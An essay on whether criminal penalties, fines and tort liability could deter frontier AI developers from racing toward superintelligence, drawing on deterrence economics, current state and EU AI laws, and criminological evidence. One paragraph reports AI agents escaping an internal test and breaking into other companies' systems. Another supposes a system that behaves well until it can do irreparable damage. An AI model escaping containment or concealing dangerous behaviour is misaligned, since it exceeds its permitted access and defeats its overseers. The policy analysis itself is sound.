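# Deterring AI Developers: Whether Criminal Penalties Can Change the Race to Build AGI

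## What deterrence means, and the penalties AI developers face today

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty for it. Governments use it against burglary and price-fixing. In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bills that threaten prison for people who build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. If such a bill became law, a company might have the chips, data and staff to train a forbidden model, and suspect that two or three rivals were about to train one. Its executives could go to prison for training the model. What would stop them from training it anyway?

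Courts also punish for purposes other than deterrence, and a law can serve them without deterring anybody. Prison incapacitates an executive, who can no longer direct a training run, though colleagues still can. Retribution gives offenders what they deserve, and public condemnation marks the act as wrong. Any of these purposes might justify a prison term for building superintelligence. But a ban is meant to stop anyone from building it in the first place, and only deterrence works that early.

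Criminologists also distinguish individual deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it, from general deterrence, the effect of a known threat of punishment on everyone else. General deterrence matters far more here. Imprisoning a burglar may prevent later burglaries, but a sentence imposed after a company has built the forbidden system would prevent much less.

The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that punishment deters more through its certainty and promptness than through its cruelty, so a mild penalty can work if it reliably follows the crime. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, assumed that would-be offenders weigh the likely pain against the gain and refrain when the pain is greater. He wanted penalties to rise with the gravity of the act. If a lesser crime and murder both carry the death penalty, someone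 who commits the lesser crime has a reason to kill the witness. AI law could have the same problem. If a late safety report and a forbidden training run carry the same penalty, that penalty gives a company whose report is already late no further reason to avoid the run.

Researchers still use three terms from this tradition. Certainty is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation, although many studies measure only the probability of getting caught. Severity is the size of the penalty if a court imposes it, and swiftness is how soon the penalty follows the violation. Economists multiply certainty by severity to get an expected penalty. The theory assumes that the person under threat knows the law, has some idea of the odds, and weighs the penalty against the gain before acting. Many ordinary offenders do none of this, though a company with a legal department plausibly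 comes closer.

### Criminal and civil penalties

Most penalties for companies are civil or administrative. A civil penalty is money that a public authority typically recovers by suing. A regulator imposes an administrative fine itself, usually with a right of appeal to a court. A criminal penalty requires a prosecution and a conviction, which affects how hard it is to impose and how much it hurts.

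A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while most American civil cases require only a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. Civil law can also shift the burden of proof to the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects certain employees who report dangers. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an employee who sues over retaliation need only show by a preponderance that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. A criminal court ordinarily could not require a defendant to disprove guilt in this way.

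Serious crimes usually require that the defendant acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. Civil penalties often require much less, so a company that forgets to publish a document on time may owe a penalty regardless of what its managers knew or intended.

Criminal penalties also carry stigma and the risk of prison. A conviction marks a person as a criminal, which a civil penalty does not. A company can pay a fine out of revenue, so that its shareholders bear the cost, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Moving from civil to criminal penalties therefore makes punishment more severe but, other things equal, less certain, because prosecutors have more to prove. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on whether severity or certainty matters more to the people who run AI companies.

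### Frontier developers and the race

Those people work for a small number of firms. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California and New York use computing power as a measurable stand-in for capability. Under both states' laws, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. California's legislators seem to have expected computing power to become a less accurate measure of capability, since SB 53 requires a state department to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether the definition still identifies the companies training the most capable models.

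The leaders of these companies often describe themselves as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI agents smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also argued against particular regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in the race with China.

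The reasoning behind such statements is that the prize is close, that it is enormous, and that whoever arrives first may gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. On that view a developer that slows down gives up the prize and perhaps hands it to somebody worse. Each one gains by moving faster than its rivals, even if all of them would be safer going slower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the conclusion. They argue that racing is in nobody's interest, and they doubted in 2025 that a true race had begun. For deterrence, though, what the executives believe may matter more than who is right, because an executive who expects a rival to build the system anyway sees less point in holding back. (In AI policy "deterrence" can also mean threats by one state against another, as it does when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss it, and that is a different question from whether criminal law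 can restrain companies.)

### The penalties in current law

The main laws written for frontier developers threaten money, and none of the penalties described below includes prison.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" setting out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. These developers must also report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. A developer that fails to publish or report, makes misleading statements about these risks, or breaks its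 own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue for.

The company writes that framework itself. SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must cover, but sets no level of danger above which a developer must stop. A developer that describes its precautions honestly, follows them and files its reports on time can train any model it likes without incurring this penalty. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

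New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The text from the New York State Senate sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, again in an action by the Attorney General. The act's one outright prohibition bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration rule, which a company satisfies by identifying itself, its offices, its major owners and its contacts, and by paying its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator can fine a company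 $1,000 a day for failing to file. Officials are preparing to enforce the act. The registration portal is open, and the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports.

Both states considered much larger penalties. New York's earlier version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. The state's previous attempt, SB 1047, based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If the computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100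 million and then $300 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill after objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). This history suggests that a severe penalty can deter developers only if legislators can enact it despite the industry's opposition.

The European Union can impose larger fines. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the maximum is 3% for any company with turnover above €500 million. The fine is administrative, so the Commission's AI Office can impose it without first winning a lawsuit.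 The Act's safety duties are also broader than the American ones. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, and the AI Office can evaluate models and demand corrective steps. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which may well be a more serious threat than a fine to a company that depends on selling access to its models.

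The AI Office first used these powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

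The United States has no comparable federal statute. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and notes that the bills before Congress have not become law. Congress has, however, applied criminal law to the use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, but it does not cover the training of powerful models. It is the only enacted statute in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of selected bills up to August.

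The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would require developers above the 10^26 line to submit their systems to testing by the Department of Energy and, on request, to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer that refused, or deployed a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, lists fines but no prison term, and shows no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

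The sums are easier to judge against a company's income. The table takes a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Penalty | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | 0.01% |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | 0.01%, then 0.03% |
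| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed | At least $1 million per day | At least 3.65% for a full year |

The state penalties can add up if a company commits many violations, and bad publicity may hurt it more than the penalty does. Still, $1 million alone seems very unlikely to stop a company of this size from doing something it badly wanted to do. The European fine is large enough for a board to take seriously. General criminal law also applies, so an executive who defrauds investors about a model's safety can already go to prison. The new bills would also make building the system itself punishable by prison.

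Before that threat changes what a company does, a number of things have to go right, roughly in this order:

1. Legislators must define the crime so that it covers the dangerous act before any harm occurs, and so that a company can tell in advance where the line runs.
2. Investigators must find out that somebody has crossed the line, possibly inside a private data centre and with no victim to complain.
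3. Prosecutors must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, including the defendant's state of mind, and soon enough to matter.
4. The punishment must reach the people who make the decision. A fine that shareholders pay may not.
5. Those people must see all this coming, believe that the government will act, and count the penalty as heavier than what they stand to gain.
6. They must still hold back when they think that a rival will go ahead.
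7. The law must reach developers abroad, or other countries must pass similar laws, so that the work does not move to wherever it remains legal.

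## How a penalty enters a company's calculation

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how people weigh the penalty for breaking the law against the gain. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of a 1968 paper, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have ordinary motives, but their costs and benefits differ from other people's. This is a strong assumption to make about murderers, but companies decide whether to build a factory in much the same way, so the model may well fit companies better than the burglars and car thieves in Becker's examples.

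In the simplest version the actor is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters. A certain loss of $10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 are equally bad. Call the gain from the violation G, the probability of punishment p, and the size of the punishment F. A risk-neutral actor breaks the law if

G > p × F

Here G is the company's gain beyond what it would have earned by obeying the law. A developer that could make nearly as much from smaller, legal models gains little by training a forbidden one, so a modest fine may stop it. The formula applies when the offender keeps G even after a conviction. If a court would order the company to delete the model, the company keeps the gain only when it escapes punishment, so it breaks the law if (1 − p) × G > p × F.

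Punishment usually comes years after the gain. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published in 1970) described the professional criminal as discounting future costs and returns to their present value, as an investor would. With a yearly discount rate r and a delay of t years, a penalty of F has a present value of F / (1 + r)^t. At 10% a year, a $5 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to about $3.1 billion today. Executives who expect superintelligence to transform the economy within those five years might discount the fine far more steeply.

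### How large the fine should be

Becker wanted to know how much crime a society should put up with, given that police and courts cost money. Suppose that a violation does harm H. If the company expects to pay exactly H on average, it will go ahead only when its gain exceeds the harm. That requires p × F = H, or

F = H / p

In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, Shavell (2003) sets the fine higher than the harm to make up for the violators who get away. If the harm is 100 and the authorities punish half of all violations, the fine should be 200. If they punish a quarter, it should be 400. Becker would also charge offenders for the cost of catching them, and he saw the chance of escape as the justification for triple damages in antitrust cases.

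This rule treats the fine as a price. A company whose gain exceeds the harm pays it and continues. Becker accepted this, writing that if some restraints of trade did more good than harm, compensating fines would let them continue. But lawmakers who want nobody to build superintelligence need p × F to exceed G for every company, so the fine must be larger than G / p.

If the harm always exceeds the gain, as supporters of a ban presumably believe, a fine of H / p achieves the stricter aim too. Harm is also the safer basis for a fine, as Shavell explains. Suppose that an act brings in $1,000 and does $1 million of damage. If a court tries to take away the gain but estimates it at $950, the offender keeps a $50 profit. A fine based on the damage would still deter even if the court's estimate were far too low. Basing the fine on gain would be unreliable for a superintelligent system, because nobody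 can estimate the gain from one to within 5%.

A risk-neutral actor responds only to the expected fine, p × F, so a government can achieve the same deterrence with very different levels of spending. Raising p, the chance of punishment, requires more investigators, prosecutors and judges. Raising F, the fine, costs almost nothing because a fine only transfers money from the offender to the public. In Shavell's example, each person owns $10,000. A $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of punishment gives an expected fine of $100. A $10,000 fine with a 1% chance gives the same expected fine and needs far less policing. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies that the government should fine offenders everything they own and spend very little on catching them.

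Becker derived that result for offenders who are neutral or averse to risk, but he had reservations about recommending it. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme, so raising F can lower p. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, English law made many crimes punishable by death, but courts seldom enforced the penalty for the less serious ones. A jury might likewise hesitate to send a well-known engineer to prison for decades over a training run that had hurt nobody.

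Attitudes to risk also determine whether p or F matters more. To a risk-averse actor, a loss twice as large is more than twice as bad, so a 20% chance of paying $1,000 deters more than a 40% chance of paying $500, although both average $200. Doubling the fine therefore deters this actor more than doubling the odds, while the reverse is true for an actor who likes risk. In Becker's time, people with experience of the courts generally said that the odds mattered more, and he inferred from this that offenders like risk. Later measurements broadly support the view that the odds matter more.

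Shavell suggests that people who are cautious with money may be risk-seeking about prison, because much of the suffering comes from going there at all and because they give little weight to distant years. They may then find one year in prison for certain worse than an even chance of two. AI executives have a good deal of reputation to lose. If they feel this way about prison, doubling the odds of any sentence would deter them more than lengthening a sentence from ten years to twenty.

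### A worked example

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion a year would gain $20 billion by training a forbidden model. The law caps the fine at 10% of turnover, or $5 billion, and the company puts the chance of punishment at 0.3. The expected fine is 0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion, so the company comes out $18.5 billion ahead on average. Better policing would not deter it, because even if punishment were certain, it would pay $5 billion and keep $15 billion.

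At p = 0.3, a fine deters this company only if it exceeds $20 billion / 0.3, or about $67 billion, which is more than its annual turnover. The table shows the effect of several fines on the company, assuming it is worth $150 billion after its debts.

| Hypothetical fine | Amount | Chance of punishment | Expected fine | Outweighs a $20 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover, as in the EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 0.3 | $0.45 billion | No |
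| 10% of turnover | $5 billion | 0.3 | $1.5 billion | No |
| 10% of turnover, certain | $5 billion | 1 | $5 billion | No |
| No cap | $70 billion | 0.3 | $21 billion | Barely |
| Everything the company owns | $150 billion | 0.3 | $45 billion | Yes |

On these figures the problem is the cap, because the company could pay a fine large enough to deter it if a legislature were willing to set one. But this result depends heavily on the $20 billion. Executives who expected the first superintelligent system to be worth $1 trillion would readily risk the whole $150 billion. A court order to delete the system would then matter more than any fine. At p = 0.3, the order reduces the expected gain by $300 billion, while the largest possible fine reduces it by $45 billion. This assumes that a court could still enforce the order against a company that controlled a superintelligent system.

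Fines are even larger under the harm-based rule. If the violation would do $100 billion of harm, and the chance of punishment is 0.25, the fine should be $100 billion / 0.25 = $400 billion, which is eight times the company's turnover and well over twice what it owns.

### When the company cannot pay

A court that orders a company to pay $400 billion cannot collect more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this limit affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million. Once the plant is running, the company may also spend too little on safety.

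The size of the problem depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose the developer worth $150 billion runs a 5% risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a $2 billion safety programme would cut the risk to 4%. The programme prevents $10 billion of harm on average, so the company ought to pay for it. Under strict liability the company expects to lose $7.5 billion without the programme (5% of $150 billion) and $8 billion with it (4% of $150 billion, plus the $2 billion for the programme), so it saves money by doing without. Under a negligence rule the company buys the programme, because taking proper care frees it from liability.

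Shavell proves more generally that companies unable to pay for the harm they might do take better care under negligence than under strict liability. But negligence leaves a careful company free to run the remaining 4% risk at no cost to itself, even if the project is worth much less than $40 billion. It also requires courts to determine what proper care would have been, which may be hard for a technology that its own makers do not fully understand.

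One way to reduce the fine needed is to punish the risky act, whether or not it causes harm. In an example from Shavell's 2003 chapters, an act has a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of damage. A $100 penalty for the act deters as well as a $1,000 penalty for the damage, and the offender needs only $100 to pay it. For a training run with a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion. With p at 0.25, the fine would be $40 billion, which the hypothetical developer could pay. The authorities would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that had never happened, but they could act before a catastrophe that might leave no court to punish anyone.

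The other way is to threaten something besides money. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argued that prison becomes worth using when the fine needed to deter would exceed what the offender owns. This is more likely when the offender is poor, punishment is improbable, or the gain is large. Preventing the act also matters more when the expected harm is great. A frontier developer is not poor, but the argument can still apply to it because its possible gains and the possible harm are so large.

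Shavell treats prison as a last resort because it is expensive. The public pays for the cells and loses the prisoner's work. A court should therefore normally take all of an offender's money before adding any time in prison. If someone with $30,000 faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison, a $30,000 fine and perhaps one year would deter just as well and cost less. By that standard, a bill that threatened prison but capped the company's fine at a few per cent of turnover would add prison before making full use of fines. But the company would pay the fine and an executive would serve the sentence, and a prison term has to outweigh what the executive personally stands to gain. If no available sentence could do that, prison should not be used under Shavell's model, since it would cost money and deter nobody. The model leaves out incapacitation and the other purposes of punishment.

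### The civil alternative

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants civil liability to provide most of the deterrence. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three writers who saw liability as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrived. Weil accepts that ordinary damages are not enough. If an AI system killed a million people, the award would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any insurance policy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

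The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines a proposal that combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost. The required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages would cover the risks that nobody can insure. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes these damages as a way to "pull forward" the expected cost of a catastrophe whose victims no company could compensate.

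Suppose an AI system breaks out of its test environment and does $10 million of damage, and one in a thousand such accidents would instead have become a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion per accident, so a court would add $1 billion to the $10 million. The developer can pay that, and the court would in effect be charging it for part of the catastrophe after each smaller accident, while the company still exists. If the developer expects several such bills, it has a reason to prevent the accidents.

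Developers pay these punitive damages only if near misses happen. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that liability can deter large incidents only when smaller and more likely ones accompany them. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do irreparable damage would never trigger the punitive award. Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil proposes tying the damages to how closely the two risks are correlated, which seems right in principle but very hard for a judge to calculate.

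A company pays damages only if somebody sues or threatens to. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of at least one other company. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) notes that OpenAI itself called the episode a "warning shot", so it was the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The prospect of a billion-dollar award might have changed that choice. But a victim can still settle privately for much less than the public has at stake, while a prosecutor can bring a case even if the victim does not sue.

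Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability but argues that damages only move money from one party to another. A criminal court can also condemn the company in public, order it to withdraw a model, and put it on probation with a supervised compliance programme. The power to order a withdrawal probably matters most for deterrence, because it removes the company's gain. The European Commission already has a similar power, however, so it is not unique to criminal law.

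Compulsory insurance is in one respect the most attractive part of Weil's scheme. A company pays the premium with certainty and before any accident, so neither delay nor the chance of escaping detection weakens its effect. If the premium equals the expected harm, the company will go ahead only when the project is worth that much. Shavell found that an insured company takes proper care when insurers can observe its precautions and adjust the premium accordingly. Otherwise, full insurance removes the financial reason to take precautions, and a company that had worried about losing its own assets may become more careless. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may keep out firms with few assets whose projects are worthwhile. An insurer of frontier AI would have to judge safety work inside the laboratory and would have no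 history of catastrophes from which to set the premium. The requirement would also need enforcement, since a developer prepared to defy a ban on superintelligence would presumably train the system uninsured as well.

Some of these ideas have reached draft legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect or negligence, which the institute considers impossible when the laboratories hold the evidence. All the developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect from the richest of them. But the bill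 covers only harm on the scale that companies are most likely to be unable to pay for, and the institute's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages for near misses. The bill would therefore leave Shavell's judgment-proof problem largely unsolved for the very worst outcomes.

### The dispute in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability when their systems kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The shield would cover disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would qualify only if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the incident intentionally or recklessly.

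OpenAI supported the bill, saying that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities do not usually escape liability just because they meant no harm, and that intent involving AI would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". The experts Munis consulted in April 2026 thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

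There is an economic case for some limit on liability, because liability greater than the harm can discourage useful work, and a company that expects courts to make mistakes may abandon a project that would have benefited everyone. SB 3444 goes much further than correcting for these problems. It would set F at zero for a merely careless developer, so the expected penalty would be zero whatever the value of p. OpenAI's support for the bill is also slight evidence that developers take liability seriously, since a company that ignored liability would have less reason to seek protection from it.

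The threshold would also give a company less financial reason to spend money on keeping a bad accident from becoming a terrible one. A careless developer could still face a claim if its system did $900 million of damage, but could escape one if the damage reached $1.1 billion.

### Marginal deterrence

Bentham's rule, by contrast, was that penalties should rise with the gravity of the act. The economist George Stigler used the term marginal deterrence for the extra discouragement an offender faces at each further step. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, Stigler wrote, "he had just as well take $5,000." In his view, small offences need mild penalties so that severe ones remain available for worse offences. He thought this was a better reason for moderate punishment than Becker's, which counted the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that society places any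 value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime.

Stigler's condition is that the expected penalty must rise at least as fast as the expected gain. Suppose that a company has trained a model slightly above a computing limit, and that building superintelligence would be worth another $15 billion. If the probability of punishment, p, is 0.3, the punishment for building superintelligence must be at least $50 billion greater, in monetary terms, than the punishment for exceeding the limit. Part of the increase in the expected penalty can come from a higher p, because, as Stigler observed, the state pursues people who commit larger crimes more tenaciously.

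A later paper, *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, models penalties across different crimes and finds that, in the most general case, a more harmful act does not always call for a heavier sanction, because some acts are harder to deter than others and punishment is costly. Limits on punishment still create a problem for AI laws, and they count against the policy of very high fines and little policing. If the fine for a modest breach already takes everything the company owns, a grave breach cannot bring a larger one. Prison terms have a similar limit at a life sentence. Legislators who want heavier penalties for grave breaches therefore have to set lower ones for modest breaches, which gives a company less reason to avoid the first modest breach.

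## Certainty, severity and swiftness: the evidence from ordinary crime

Since the 1960s, researchers have tested whether offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment or to its severity, and most reviews conclude that likelihood matters more. If that holds for AI companies, a legislature would do better to hire inspectors than to lengthen prison terms. But the evidence comes mainly from people who steal, sell drugs or drive drunk, and the usual summary that certainty deters more than severity is too broad.

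### What the reviews support

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews research by economists, mostly from the previous twenty years. It finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) ranks certainty first, swiftness second and severity last. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary for American policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

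That summary draws on a 2013 review by Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Deterrence*, Nagin restates his conclusion more precisely. An offender goes to prison only if the police catch him, a prosecutor charges him, a court convicts him and the judge chooses prison. If the chances at these four stages are 50%, 80%, 75% and 50%, the overall chance of prison is 15%. Making prison automatic after conviction would raise it to 30%, and so would catching every offender.

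Nagin found good evidence of deterrence only for catching more offenders. Almost all the research on certainty concerns the chance of getting caught, and he says it does not address laws that require prison afterwards. The finding that certainty deters therefore does not support a mandatory prison term for building superintelligence.

The prospect of arrest may deter people because they can lose friends, family and work if they are arrested, whatever the court later decides. Criminologists call this the fear of arrest. An executive might similarly fear a search of the company's offices, because investors and senior staff could leave long before any trial.

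Some of the best evidence on whether the risk of getting caught deters crime comes from sudden changes in policing. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street robbery rose sharply, but fraud and similar crimes changed less. When the American government raised its terrorism alert level in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the Mall in Washington reportedly rose by half, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls to report crimes fell by 6% to 13%.

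Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being visibly present where crimes might otherwise happen. He doubts that better detective work does much to raise the risk of capture. This is a problem for AI law, because an illegal training run is more like fraud than street robbery, and police don't patrol data centres. An inspector with standing access to records of how a company uses its chips would be closer to a sentinel than a prosecutor who reads the company's emails two years later.

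### Longer sentences

Of the five studies of imprisonment that Nagin considered convincing, one found a large deterrent effect, one a moderate effect and three no effect.

The threat of jail had a large effect in New Jersey, where researchers worked with probation offices on 198 people who owed court-ordered payments and could afford them. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017), a review for a foundation that funded criminal justice reform, reports that only 13% of the people whom the offices treated as usual paid everything they owed, compared with 39% of those who received a notice threatening them with jail. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". The threat of a short spell in jail was enough to make more people pay, provided they believed it would happen.

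The three studies that found little or no effect looked at much heavier penalties. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases so that offenders with a criminal record would serve longer sentences, but this had no apparent effect on gun homicide. The other two studies examined young people reaching the age at which they face harsher punishment in adult courts. In Florida, offending hardly changed at the eighteenth birthday. In a national survey, young men thought jail had become more likely once they came of age, but there was no convincing change in how much crime they reported committing.

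California's "three strikes" law of 1994 is an example of a moderate effect. Under the original law, somebody with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people who had two such convictions with people who had been tried twice for such crimes but convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. The outcome of a trial depends partly on luck, such as the quality of a witness or a lawyer, so the two groups should have been similar except that only the first faced 25 years to life for another felony.

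That group's arrest rate was about 15% lower in Roodman's recalculation. The difference did not appear among people with equivalent records in Illinois and New York, which had no such law. However, the expected sentence had roughly quadrupled, from 64 months to 22 years. The elasticity, or percentage change in crime for each 1% increase in the sentence, was −0.12, so a sentence 10% longer reduced crime by 1.2%.

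Even this may be too high, because the people facing a third strike may have been less inclined to crime to begin with. Roodman reran the analysis and found that they had an average of 7.57 earlier arrests, against 8.53 for the comparison group. Nearly all the difference was in drug arrests, which were 31% lower. For the main violent and property crimes, the gap was 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

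A study of American gun laws points to an effect of about the same size. Gun robberies fell by 18% within three years after states added extra prison time for crimes committed with guns, an elasticity of about −0.1. Roodman considers that result fragile too, because modest changes to the method alter it.

The response was much stronger in Italy. In July 2006 its parliament passed a pardon that suspended up to three years of most prisoners' sentences, and almost 22,000 people left prison on 1 August. Anyone who committed another crime within five years and received a sentence of more than two years for it would also have to serve the suspended time. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime because one had entered prison a year earlier.

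*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) followed 20,950 of these former prisoners for seven months, during which 11.5% returned to prison. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points. The paper estimates an elasticity of −0.74, six times the Californian figure, which implies that a 25% increase in the expected sentence would reduce reoffending by about 18%.

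People with more suspended time had also served less of their sentence. If prison itself makes people more likely to reoffend, some of the difference came from their earlier release rather than the threat. Roodman's best guess is that deterrence explains much of the result, but he says it is hard to be sure. He also points out that the threat was unusually vivid, since each prisoner knew how many months of his own sentence were suspended. Most criminals know only vaguely about a change in sentencing law, if they know at all. An AI company's lawyers would explain a new AI law to its executives in detail, so in this respect the executives would resemble the Italian prisoners more than Californian ones. But Drago and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to people who have never been in prison, which presumably includes most AI executives.

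### Why adding years to a long sentence does little

The Italian response almost disappeared among people whose original sentences were longer than 69 months. Drago and colleagues infer that the more dangerous offenders were not deterred, but a few extra months may also matter less to somebody who already expects a long sentence. Nagin takes the second view of the evidence as a whole. He argues that the first months of prison deter and each further year adds less, until lengthening an already long sentence adds little or possibly no deterrence.

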